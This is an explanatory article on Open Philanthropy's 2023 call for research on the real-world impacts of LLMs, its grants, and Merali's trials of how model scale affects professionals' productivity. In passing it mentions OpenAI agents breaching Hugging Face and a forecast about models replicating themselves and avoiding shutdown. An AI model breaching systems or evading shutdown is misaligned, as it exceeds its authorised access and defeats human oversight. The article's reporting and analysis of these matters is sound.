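# Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for studies and forecasts of the real-world impacts of LLM systems

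## Why Open Philanthropy asked for evidence on what LLMs do in the world

On 10 November 2023, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals (the "impacts call") to study and forecast the real-world impacts of large language model (LLM) systems. An LLM, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An LLM system is a product or tool built from one, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The call closed in May 2024, after Open Philanthropy had granted about $2 million for trials, surveys, a collection of use cases and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy paid for this work because it thought sensible AI policy depended on how much these systems would be able to do outside the laboratory within a few years, and experts disagreed widely about that.

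### The funder and its interest in AI

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), though for most of its history it worked mainly as outside staff for Good Ventures. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, keeping its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and was handling a growing amount of other donors' money. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) adds that many outsiders thought it and Good Ventures were the same organization, and that "open" partly referred to a level of transparency, including published notes from nearly every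 conversation with experts, that it had not kept up as it grew.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began working on risks from advanced AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. A company that builds a more capable model is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Coefficient Giving therefore expects competing companies to spend too little on safety, and thinks philanthropy can fill the gap.

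The donors also had ties to the companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. So at the time of the 2023 call, they still had a financial interest in a company whose products the grantees might study. The funder remains prominent in AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

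### The disagreement of late 2023

Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's funding for research that could clarify risks from AI, led the drafting of the impacts call and a companion request published the same day. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) wrote that some experts, surprised by the progress that led to GPT-4, predicted that AI systems would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought people had overstated what LLMs could do and expected a modest impact before the technology ran into fundamental limits. About two weeks later, the slides for a webinar about the requests, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, described the disagreement more bluntly, with some people expecting LLMs to automate most remote jobs within a few years and others considering them a parlor trick.

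In the companion request, Open Philanthropy shortened the bolder forecast to five to twenty years. For that view it cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers, along with statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the sceptics it cited Yann LeCun, who expected researchers to abandon the current type of LLM within a few years; Andrew Ng, who thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away; and Gary Marcus, who thought it at least 80% likely that reaching human level would require more than deep learning alone.

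The cited sources disagree somewhat less directly than the summary suggests. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wrote that "we must take seriously the possibility" of such systems, and OpenAI called them "conceivable" within ten years, but neither statement is quite a prediction. The sceptics were talking about human-level intelligence, and a system could change a great many jobs without it. Ng's 30 to 50 years would even fit within "decades". The two camps were probably answering partly different questions, which is a reason to ask about particular tasks, users and dates.

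Open Philanthropy argued that the matter needed settling because governments ought to act very differently depending on the answer. If LLM systems would soon outperform people at everything, they could probably cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or through goals that nobody intended them to have. Open Philanthropy thought that very strict rules could then be warranted, up to a globally enforced ban on developing the most advanced LLMs. If the fears were science fiction, the same rules would be a damaging overreach. If the truth lay in between, policymakers would need to know which abilities were coming to target the risks without losing the benefits. The impacts call, which the funder now keeps online as Coefficient Giving's *[Closed] Request for Proposals*, similarly says that experts did not agree on what LLM systems would be capable of, and that the right approach to policy and safety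 depended on the answer.

The argument relies on the assumption that people who agreed about capabilities would come closer to agreeing on policy. That is plausible, but people who share a forecast can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable or whether a government could enforce a ban.

### Why benchmark scores would not settle it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Two of the best known in 2023 were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from practice exams in many subjects, and MATH, which has problems from high-school mathematics contests. Scores on both had risen fast.

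Most benchmarks tested whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Few tested LLM agents, which take a sequence of actions towards a goal, and those few mostly used games or small web tasks, such as cancelling an order. Open Philanthropy argued that even a perfect score on the web tasks would not make it obvious how close an agent was to doing more consequential work.

The best evidence for this came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and experienced forecasters debate the chances of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 7.5% and 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best model of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH and about 89%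 on MMLU, so they disagreed about what such scores would mean. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, so most of the expected rise had already happened when the calls went out, but the disagreement about risk was no closer to being resolved.

Forecasters had also struggled to predict the benchmark scores themselves. In August 2023, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper described on their blog Planned Obsolescence a mid-2021 contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, estimated scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model got 68%. On MATH they expected about 13%, and the best model got 50%. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 also misjudged practical milestones. They thought it would take years before a model could write an essay for a high-school history class, but models could do it within months.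 Cotra and Piper acknowledged that predictions of benchmark scores had improved after 2022, but concluded that researchers needed to get good at predicting what models would do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks".

Higher scores have not closed this gap. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a 2026 paper, notes that models have begun to max out most major benchmarks and asks whether that means they can ship a real product or navigate a government bureaucracy.

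### From a four-page document to two calls

Cotra had written the idea down before either call existed. In a four-page document from late July and early August 2023, she wished for far more systematic research into what language-model systems can and cannot do, using measures as close to real-world effects as possible. Much of the document was about agents, and she wanted tests that included tasks nearly as hard as automating a whole profession. She also asked for randomized trials of how much LLMs help people, proper polls of users, collections of real cases from places like Reddit, and forecasts. She wanted the trials to compare models of different sizes, and she was especially interested in trials on programming and AI research, because LLMs that help people build better LLMs could make progress speed itself up.

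Cotra also took seriously the objection that measuring capabilities could do harm, by revealing commercial uses to investors or helping developers improve their models faster. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people working on existential risk from AI what they thought. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. One of those four doubted the premise, arguing that tests might give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they showed danger. The result is only partly reassuring, since Cotra chose whom to ask and, as one critic pointed out, had a good deal of influence over funding in their field.

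Open Philanthropy first drafted a single request, then split it in two. The companion request, the benchmark call, funded tests of how well LLM agents perform consequential tasks. Each project had to produce a set of tasks and results from at least one agent attempting them. Open Philanthropy favoured tasks that come up in real professions, wanted the hardest of them to take a human expert a few hours or more, and preferred scores that would rise gradually as models improved instead of jumping from failure to success. The benchmark call excluded randomized trials and surveys of expert opinion, which belonged under the impacts call, labelled "everything else" on the webinar slides.

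In software, for example, a team answering the benchmark call might build a test in which an agent has to reorganize a large body of code on its own. A team answering the impacts call might give half of a group of programmers an AI assistant and measure how much faster they work than the other half.

Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million through its benchmark call by the time the call closed in July 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, roughly twelve times what it spent through the impacts call. Open Philanthropy listed one benchmark grant, for tests of whether agents can accelerate AI research, at $1,052,500. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the resulting benchmarks.

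### Four kinds of evidence

The impacts call invited a wide range of projects, but most of the findings Open Philanthropy funded through it come from randomized trials, surveys, collected cases or expert forecasts. Researchers can use each method to answer questions they couldn't answer with the others.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 100 programmers, give an AI assistant to those who get heads, and set everyone the same job. Because the toss doesn't depend on skill or enthusiasm, the two groups should on average differ only in having the assistant, so the researchers can attribute any difference in results too large for luck to the assistant. In the impacts call, Coefficient Giving cites one such trial, a 2022 study by GitHub in which programmers using its Copilot assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour,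 compared with about two hours for those without it.

Such a result describes one task, one group of people and one version of the tool. In another trial that the call cites, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group but did some worse, so a different mix of tasks could have produced a different average. A newer model may also be released before the results are published, and users get more practice in the meantime. Nor does a trial measure how many people will use the tool when they have to seek it out themselves.

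Researchers can use a survey for that. If 300 out of 1,000 randomly chosen adults say they used a chatbot last week, the share in the whole population is probably within about three percentage points of 30%, provided that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Random selection matters because a poll of a technology site's readers could be far off even if it were much larger. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had seen only informal polls on LLM use. But even a good survey records only what people say. Someone who reports saving an hour a day may be guessing, and can't observe how long the same work would have taken without the chatbot.

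Collected cases are accounts of actual use that researchers gather from wherever people share them. A Reddit post might describe how a chatbot fixed an office worker's spreadsheet formula but then invented a function that doesn't exist. Thousands of such posts can reveal uses that no survey designer would think to ask about, and ways the tools tend to fail. They can't show how common these uses and failures are, because people post what they find impressive, funny or infuriating, and nobody counts the uneventful uses. Coefficient Giving accepted in the call that the cases would not be a representative sample, and wanted them for qualitative patterns.

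Trials, surveys and cases describe systems that already exist, whereas the policy question was about the next few years. An expert forecast is the probability that an informed person gives for a clearly defined event by a set date, such as a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a certain professional exam by the end of next year. A single forecast is hard to judge by its outcome, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Over many questions, though, about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 30% should happen. Superforecasters are identified by records of this kind, but their inaccurate forecast on MATH suggests that a good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI.

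The impacts call asked especially for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. Imagine two people who agree that the chance of some serious harm is 20% if a model passes a certain test and 2% if none does. One thinks a pass is 80% likely and the other 5%. Their overall estimates of the harm are then:

- 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 2% = 16.4%
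- 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

Their estimates are far apart because they expect different results from the test, and a pass would bring both to 20%. If they had disagreed about the 20% itself, no test result would have done much to settle the disagreement.

Open Philanthropy already had a real case like this. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, researchers asked a concerned group and a sceptical group how likely it was that, by 2030, an outside evaluator would conclude that a leading AI model could work out how to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median answer was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. Supposing that an evaluator had reached this conclusion made the sceptics more concerned. They might not actually change their minds if it happened, because people can find fault with a test once they dislike its result, and a conditional forecast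 made years in advance is only a statement of what someone expects to think.

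## What the call invited and where the money went

Open Philanthropy listed eight kinds of research it might fund through the impacts call, from randomized trials to online games. Seven known grants, totaling $1,940,856, account for nearly all of the $2 million it reported granting. More than half of that money went to one project, a panel of experts who make regular forecasts about AI. About half of the eight kinds of research appear to have received nothing.

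### The eight kinds of project

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* presents the list as ideas that could make for a strong proposal, so applicants were free to suggest something else. In the order of the call, the ideas were:

1. Randomized trials of how much access to LLM products raises people's productivity on real tasks.
2. Polls of the public about whether people use LLM products, how much, for which tasks and how useful they find them. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in surveys that included longer interviews, and also suggested surveys about important uses such as automating software development or AI research.
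3. In-depth interviews with people putting LLM agents to work, including product teams at AI companies, firms that help other businesses adopt AI, venture capitalists and business customers.
4. Collections of real cases. A team might gather posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, invite people to submit cases to a database, or collect examples from a company's consenting customers.
5. Key numbers about AI, estimated or collected in one convenient place.
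6. Interactive experiences that let people guess what LLMs can do and then check, or see for themselves how models change as they grow.
7. Expert forecasts of what LLM systems will soon be able to do and what risks they might pose, gathered through a survey or a forecasting competition.
8. Syntheses of the existing evidence, leading to an overall judgement about what LLM systems are likely to be able to do in the near term.

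One of Open Philanthropy's models for tracking key numbers was Epoch, a research organization that gathers data on computing hardware prices and the cost of training large models. Open Philanthropy wanted similar data on the business of AI: the revenues and user numbers of LLM products, the valuations of companies exposed to them, and spending along the supply chain, including data centre construction. It also suggested tracking economy-wide figures that might respond to expectations about AI, such as real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so a widespread belief in an AI boom should raise rates before the boom arrives. But central banks and government borrowing also move rates, so an analyst would have trouble isolating AI's effect.

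The call also invited interactive projects. One example was a game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which players estimate how likely GPT-4 is to solve a problem before they see its answer. Another was a Turing test game by Cameron Jones in which players try to tell whether they are chatting with a person or a machine. If such a game became popular, researchers could analyse the players' guesses to learn how well people understand these systems. Carlini was willing to give his code to anyone who would maintain and extend it, and applicants could volunteer on the form.

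Among syntheses, Open Philanthropy most wanted a systematic, frequently updated overview limited to systems built from LLMs. The overviews it cited, such as a McKinsey market report, covered AI much more broadly. It gave an example of a synthesis, an article by the forecaster Jonathan Mann that weighed the evidence on whether LLM systems would replace technology jobs and reached a bottom-line view.

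Trials came first in the list, but nothing in the call suggests that the list was ranked. When Cotra announced the call, she gave trials, polls of the public and expert forecasts as examples, and linked to the full list, which had five more.

### Who could apply and what was out of scope

Anyone could apply, including academics, non-profits and people working on their own. Open Philanthropy would also consider funding a specific project at a company, though it warned that such grants were legally harder to make and might take longer. Grants could cover computing and paid access to LLMs if a project needed them. There was no deadline, and staff assessed applications as they arrived.

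The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, list exclusions for both calls, though the call itself has no such list. Open Philanthropy would not fund projects to build more capable LLM agents or tools. It also ruled out tests and demonstrations of misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) and of vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions).

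Although Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe, its call excluded misalignment and jailbreaks. Both calls were about whether a model can do something harmful, not whether its safeguards hold. On the page for the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted to measure how competently agents perform tasks "when they don't refuse the request".

Most toy settings, such as simple games, were also out of scope, because sceptics and believers would draw different conclusions from the same score. The slides left this exclusion somewhat open to argument, since it is hard to distinguish a game from a simulation.

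Open Philanthropy encouraged people to use the benchmark call whenever their idea fitted it. It warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under the impacts call, and that it might take longer to investigate those it funded, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities. This is plausible, since benchmark proposals were all of one kind, and staff assessing the impacts call might have had to compare projects as different as an opinion poll and a chess game. When Open Philanthropy closed the call, it gave only a total and not the number of proposals, so it isn't possible to say how many it rejected.

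The slides advertised grants of $300,000 to $3 million. The benchmark call has the same range, but the impacts call doesn't specify one. Six of the seven known grants from the impacts call were below $300,000.

### Whether the research would speed up AI

In September 2023, while the two calls were still a single draft, Cotra emailed a survey to people who worked on existential risk from AI. She told them she expected the research to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but thought two benefits outweighed this harm. If very capable AI was close, good measurements would convince more people of it. They would also make it possible to require developers to add safeguards once their models could do certain things.

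She ran the survey to guard against what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten funders each consider a project that would do slightly more harm than good, and each judges its value slightly too high or too low. Nine may decide against it, but the project still goes ahead if the tenth is optimistic enough. The decision therefore falls to whoever has made the largest error in the project's favour. A funder can reduce the danger by asking what the others think and declining to fund the project if most of them object.

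Cotra wrote to 47 people who had worked full time on the problem for several years. She tried to cover the main schools of thought, and her list included academics, employees of AI companies, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. She asked recipients to suggest anyone she had overlooked, but nobody did. Those who let her publish their names included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

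Three of the five main questions had fixed answer options, and the other two asked respondents for explanations. The first asked for their instinctive reaction, before any deep thought or deference to other people. Of the 30 people who replied, 16 chose "Yay, I like it!" and 11 said they felt torn. The second asked how independent their views were on the benefits and harms of sharing information about AI capabilities, from 1 (almost complete deference to others) to 5 (a very well-developed view of their own). Twenty-five chose 4 or 5.

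The third question asked whether, all things considered, making the request for proposals would be positive or negative. Of the 25 people who answered favourably, 11 chose "positive" and 14 only "lean positive". Nobody chose "negative". Support was broader in people's considered views than in their first reactions. Cotra went ahead because 29 of the 30 respondents, all but the one who leaned negative, would not have voted to stop her.

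People answering the question were asked to ignore what else Cotra could have done with the same effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered "positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time. Jonathan Uesato, also in favour, was even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities, which he considered more focused on safety and less useful for advancing AI in general.

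Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on what the money bought. Spending $5 million to train an advanced model on a large variety of games seemed bad to him, while smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea whether the project would help, and would rather have seen people work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities. He accepted that tests might help to set and enforce such limits but didn't expect people to use them mainly for that.

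When Cotra published the results in November, one reader asked what she thought of Soares's and Habryka's reservations. Another argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. This critic objected that Cotra chose the recipients and had influence over funding, that her email began with "I want to launch", and that the answers were not anonymous. The critic took no position on the calls themselves.

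These are fair points. Someone who may need a grant from Open Philanthropy has a reason to be polite about its plans, and one of the named respondents, Paul Christiano, was Cotra's husband. She had barred the evaluation team at his organization from applying because of the marriage. On the other hand, people who work on existential risk are presumably more worried than most about speeding up AI, so their approval is some evidence in favour of the plans. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a bare majority, but there is no similar way to calculate the effect of politeness.

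The objection seems weaker for the impacts call than for the benchmark call. A developer can use a hard set of agent tasks to find and fix a model's failures, but can do much less with a poll of office workers. None of the seven known grants had the stated purpose of training a model, the kind of spending Habryka feared. A trial that found a large gain in productivity could still attract investors. The remedy on the webinar slides was to keep some benchmarks private, which would not work for research meant to inform a public debate. But companies were already publishing favourable trials, as GitHub had done with Copilot, so a few more from academics probably made little difference.

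### The seven known grants

Two of the grants paid for randomized trials. The larger one, described in Good Ventures' *Institute for Replication — Large Language Model Replication Games*, went through the University of Ottawa to a project led by the economist Abel Brodeur. His replication games are events at which researchers try to reproduce the results of published economics papers and find errors in them, and the trials tested how much LLMs could help. The results probably appear in Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research* (2026), which has the same leader and subject. The smaller grant, described in Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects*, was for trials of how much a model's scale affects how well people perform economically relevant tasks with it.

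Open Philanthropy split the money for collecting real cases of LLM use between two universities. Its *Carnegie Mellon University — LLM Use Case Database* records a grant for a database and taxonomy led by Hong Shen and Fei Fang. A second grant for the same work went to William Wang at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, received the money for surveys and interviews. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* says David Moss was to lead a study there of how various groups use and perceive LLMs at work and in daily life.

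The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, received the other two grants. The larger funded the expert panel. The smaller, described in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations*, funded a three-month project on tests meant to show that a model has reached a capability too dangerous to accept without further safeguards. The institute was to define these tests precisely and forecast their results.

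| Recipient | Amount | Award date | Purpose | Link to the impacts call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $1,071,000 | October 2024 | Expert forecasting panel, for two years | Closing note mentions a forthcoming panel |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $266,805 | May 2024 | Database and taxonomy of LLM use cases | Grant page names the call |
| Institute for Replication, through the University of Ottawa | $174,112 | February 2024 | Randomized trials of LLM help in checking economics papers | Grant page names the call |
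| University of California, Santa Barbara | $133,402 | Around May 2024 | Same database as Carnegie Mellon | Grant page names the call |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $125,000 | April 2024 | Defining and forecasting red-line evaluations | Grant page names a "funding stream" |
| Rethink Priorities | $115,887 | April 2024 | Surveys and interviews on LLM use | Grant page names the call |
| Ali Merali | $54,650 | July 2024 | Randomized trials of the effect of model scale | Grant page names the call |
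| Total | $1,940,856 | | | |

The date for Santa Barbara is an inference, because Open Philanthropy described the two database grants together as recent.

Five of the grants are explicitly linked to the call. The link for the red-line grant is nearly as secure, since Good Ventures attributes it to a funding stream whose description matches the call's title almost exactly. The link for the panel grant is less direct. Open Philanthropy's description of it doesn't mention any call, but when Open Philanthropy closed the impacts call, it said the $2 million included a panel of experts who would forecast the capabilities and economic impacts of AI. The grant has the same purpose, and no other known grant fits that description.

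### Closing date, award dates and the gap

Open Philanthropy closed the call on 3 May 2024, but the panel's award is dated five months later, in October. Open Philanthropy had probably already decided to fund the panel by May and counted that grant toward the $2 million total before formally awarding it. The five grants dated to about May or earlier come to only $815,206. Adding the panel's grant brings the sum to $1,886,206, which is close to $2 million.

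Merali's award, dated July, also came after the closing date. Open Philanthropy may have approved it by May too, or may still have been considering it, since a call can close to new applicants while staff are still reviewing earlier applications.

The seven grants add up to $59,144 less than $2 million. The table could be missing a small grant, but the gap could just as easily be due to rounding. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that the call had led to "another $2–3 million" on top of the $25 million in benchmark grants. If the true figure is near the top of her range, the table is missing about $1 million. But she was giving a round number in conversation, and may have included related grants made after the call closed.

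A few other grants could belong to the call:

- Open Philanthropy gave Lee Foster $223,000 for a database of attempts to misuse LLMs, with quarterly reports. The project would fit the call's request for real cases, but the grant description names no call.
- Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $358,850 for a project on tripwire evaluations, tests whose results are supposed to trigger action. It described this as following its support of April 2024, which was the red-line grant, but again named no call.

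The missing reference is only weak evidence that the two grants didn't come from the call, because Open Philanthropy's earlier description of the Institute for Replication grant also left out the call, and the later one includes it. But a suitable subject isn't enough to show that a grant came from the call, so neither is in the table. Adding Foster's grant would bring the total to $2,163,856, and adding both would bring it to $2,522,706. Either total would fit what Cotra said in the interview.

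Two other records could mislead anyone adding up the grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 to test how well LLMs make forecasts, but that money came through the benchmark call. Open Philanthropy also published a second description of the panel grant, which says the experts will forecast potentially harmful capabilities and names the recipient as the Forecasting Research Initiative. The amount and the two-year term are identical, so this is almost certainly the same grant. Counting it twice would raise the total to just over $3 million.

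### How much the shares reveal about priorities

The panel received about 55% of the money in the table, the database 21%, the two sets of trials 12%, and the red-line project and the surveys about 6% each. These shares are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy cared most about forecasts and had lost interest in trials, which it had put first in its list.

The panel's share is so large mainly because the panel runs for longer. Open Philanthropy funded it for two years at about $535,000 a year, while the red-line project cost $125,000 for three months, or $500,000 a year at the same rate. Trials can be much cheaper than panels, because an economist may be able to answer a useful question by paying some professionals for a few hours of work, whereas a panel has to keep its experts coming back.

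Counting the two database grants as one, Open Philanthropy funded six projects: two of trials, two of forecasting, one of surveys and one collection of cases. Trials and forecasting were equal in number of projects, though not in dollars.

There are so few grants that missing one could also change the shares considerably, and the table may not be complete. Without the Institute for Replication grant, the remaining six would total $1,766,744, about $233,000 short of $2 million. The panel's share would rise to 61%, and the trials' share would fall almost fourfold, to 3%.

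Open Philanthropy could also choose only among the proposals it received. If few people with the right skills proposed good trials, it could have valued trials highly and still funded only two sets of them. Staff time may also have mattered, since a small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had put a lot of effort into the benchmark call, with several colleagues working on it part time. She said a sceptic could argue that she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with less effort on each.

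The Forecasting Research Institute started with some advantages. Open Philanthropy had cited the institute's 2022 tournament in the call as a model for expert forecasts, and it thanked Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, for discussions that helped shape the text. A funder can properly consult the people who know a method best, and few other groups could have run such a panel. But the largest grant is probably better evidence of an existing relationship than of how forecasting fared in open competition.

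Open Philanthropy also funded similar work from other budgets. Under a separate forecasting heading, Good Ventures lists $550,000 in May 2024 for forecasting software from Sage, whose demonstrations of AI progress the call had cited, and $10,080,000 in February 2025 for general support of the Forecasting Research Institute. The second grant alone is more than five times the total in the table, so the call's grants were only a small part of what Open Philanthropy was willing to spend on forecasts.

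The call led to no known grants for collections of key numbers, interactive experiences or syntheses, three of the eight kinds of work it invited. In-depth interviews with people deploying LLM agents were only partly covered. Rethink Priorities received money for interviews, but on how various groups use and perceive LLMs, which is a broader subject than what works for people who build and install agents.

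None of the known grants paid anyone to synthesize the results. That gap probably matters most for the call's goal of bringing experts closer to agreement, because the grantees were going to produce trials, surveys, cases and forecasts about different people, tasks and versions of the technology.

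## Randomized trials of how model scale changes professional work

In its call, Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to two existing trials, GitHub's study of programmers and a Harvard Business School study of consultants. Both compared people with one AI tool to people with none. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, used his grant to measure how much more productive people become as the model improves. He randomly assigned professionals to one of thirteen LLMs that differed in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Translators worked about 12% faster for each tenfold increase in compute. Among consultants, data analysts and managers, the effect was about half as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Merali projected that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years, but several steps in that calculation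 are weak.

### From one tool to thirteen models

In one trial, programmers with GitHub's Copilot finished their task in about half the time taken by those without it. In another, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues published in September 2023, consultants using GPT-4 did better on many tasks but worse on some. Neither trial measured how much more a better model would help.

Merali's design fills that gap. Suppose 100 randomly chosen translators get a small model and average eight minutes per text, while another 100 get a model trained with ten times the compute and average seven. Because the assignment is random, the saved minute is probably due to the model. With thirteen models, a researcher can fit a line to the results and estimate the effect of a still larger model. Machine-learning researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. Their scaling laws relate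 a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, and Merali wanted one that relates compute to people's work.

Randomization doesn't make the models alike in everything except compute. A model trained with more compute is usually also newer, and its developer may have used better data or trained it more carefully to follow instructions. Merali's estimates therefore combine the effect of compute with the effects of whatever tends to come with it. Recruiting more translators wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only thirteen models.

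In his papers on translators and on the other professions, Merali thanks Open Philanthropy for financial support but doesn't identify the grant. Open Philanthropy described its $54,650 award as support for a "series" of trials, which is consistent with it funding both papers. At the advertised rates, participants in the two trials could have earned at most about $21,600 in total, so the grant was probably large enough for both.

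### The translators

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes a trial with 300 professional translators from the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr. Equal numbers translated from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translator first translated a text without any software, so that Merali could measure their skill. They then translated five more short texts with the help of a model, except for a small control group that worked alone. The texts included a summary of an economics paper, a parliamentary question about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction. Each text took about ten minutes to translate without AI.

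Each translator earned $10 for completing all six texts, plus $2 for each text that three experienced translators graded at least 6 out of 7 on average. The bonus gave translators a reason not to simply submit the model's output unchanged.

With any of the thirteen models, the average time fell from 601 seconds to 414, or by 31%. Average grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison between models gave clearer results for quality. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators:

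- finished 51 seconds sooner, which Merali reports as 12.3%
- received grades 0.25 points higher
- earned $0.19 more per minute including bonuses, or 16.1%.

Merali's standard error for the time saving implies a 95% interval of 20 to 82 seconds, or about 5% to 20%. The true interval may be wider, because he seems to have treated all 1,392 AI-assisted translations as independent, although each person did five. Someone who is slow on one text is likely to be slow on the next, so five texts from one translator provide less information than five texts from different people. The problem is more serious if translators kept the same model throughout, which isn't clear from his description.

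Merali also found that weaker translators gained more from better models. He sorted the translators by their speed on the text they translated unaided. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half cut their time by 21.1% and the faster half by 4.9%. The gap between the two groups in seconds saved was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017).

But Merali appears to have divided both groups' savings by the same overall average time. His regression coefficients imply that, with AI, the slower half took about ten minutes per text and the faster half about four. Relative to their own averages, the slower half saved about 15% and the faster half about 10%, so the slower translators' gain was about one and a half times as large, not four times. This matters for his suggestion that larger models could affect wage inequality, since a worker's pay presumably depends on relative output.

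### The scaling formula and a hundredfold increase

Merali's scaling law takes a simple form if the time is in logarithms too:

ln(T) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here T is the time for a task and C is the model's training compute. The constant a depends on the task and the people, and b is the slope that the trial estimates. Since log₁₀(C) goes up by one whenever compute goes up tenfold, each tenfold increase changes the time by the same percentage. If compute rises by a factor k, then:

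new time ÷ old time = e^(b × log₁₀ k)

In an appendix to the translation paper, Merali estimates b at −0.0956, with a standard error of 0.0375. A tenfold increase therefore multiplies the time by e^(−0.0956) = 0.909, a saving of 9%. This is lower than his headline 12.3%, which comes from fitting a straight line to the times in seconds. A few very slow translations affect a line fitted to seconds more than one fitted to logarithms.

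For a hundredfold increase, log₁₀ k is 2:

- The time ratio is e^(−0.0956 × 2) = e^(−0.191) = 0.826.
- A translation that took 414 seconds now takes 414 × 0.826 = 342 seconds.

A hundredfold increase in compute cuts a translator's time by about 17%, or a little over a minute. Across the 95% interval for b, the new time could be between 295 and 396 seconds. If we instead apply the headline figure, a 12.3% cut for each tenfold increase, the translator needs 0.877 × 0.877 = 77% of the original time, or 318 seconds.

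Merali often reports his results per "GPT-jump", a seventyfold increase in training compute that roughly separates one numbered GPT model from the next. He multiplies the 12.3% time saving for each tenfold increase by log₁₀(70), which is 1.85, to get a 22.7% saving per jump. Compounding the savings would give 21.5%. The difference is small here, but adding percentages can't be right over long ranges, since nine tenfold increases would bring the time below zero.

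His models covered just over a hundredfold range of compute, so a hundredfold increase from the average model would already go beyond anything he tested. He cites an Epoch forecast that the largest models may use 10,000 times more compute within six years. The formula would predict a 32% saving, but nobody in the trial used a model close to that size.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

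*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, extends the method to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a site for recruiting participants in online studies. They needed at least a year of experience and a salary above $40,000, and had to pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Each did one task from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15, or $30 if experienced peers rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

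There were nine tasks. One data analyst task was to write a memo on whether a grocery site should change its checkout page, with confidence intervals for four designs. A manager had to choose a steel supplier for a transit hub, and another had to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on Greece using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund.

The gains from having any model looked large. Merali reports that earnings per minute rose by 81.3% before bonuses and 146% with them. Grades rose by 0.60 points. But average task time fell by only 101 seconds out of 1,600, or 143 seconds after adjustment for profession and task, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

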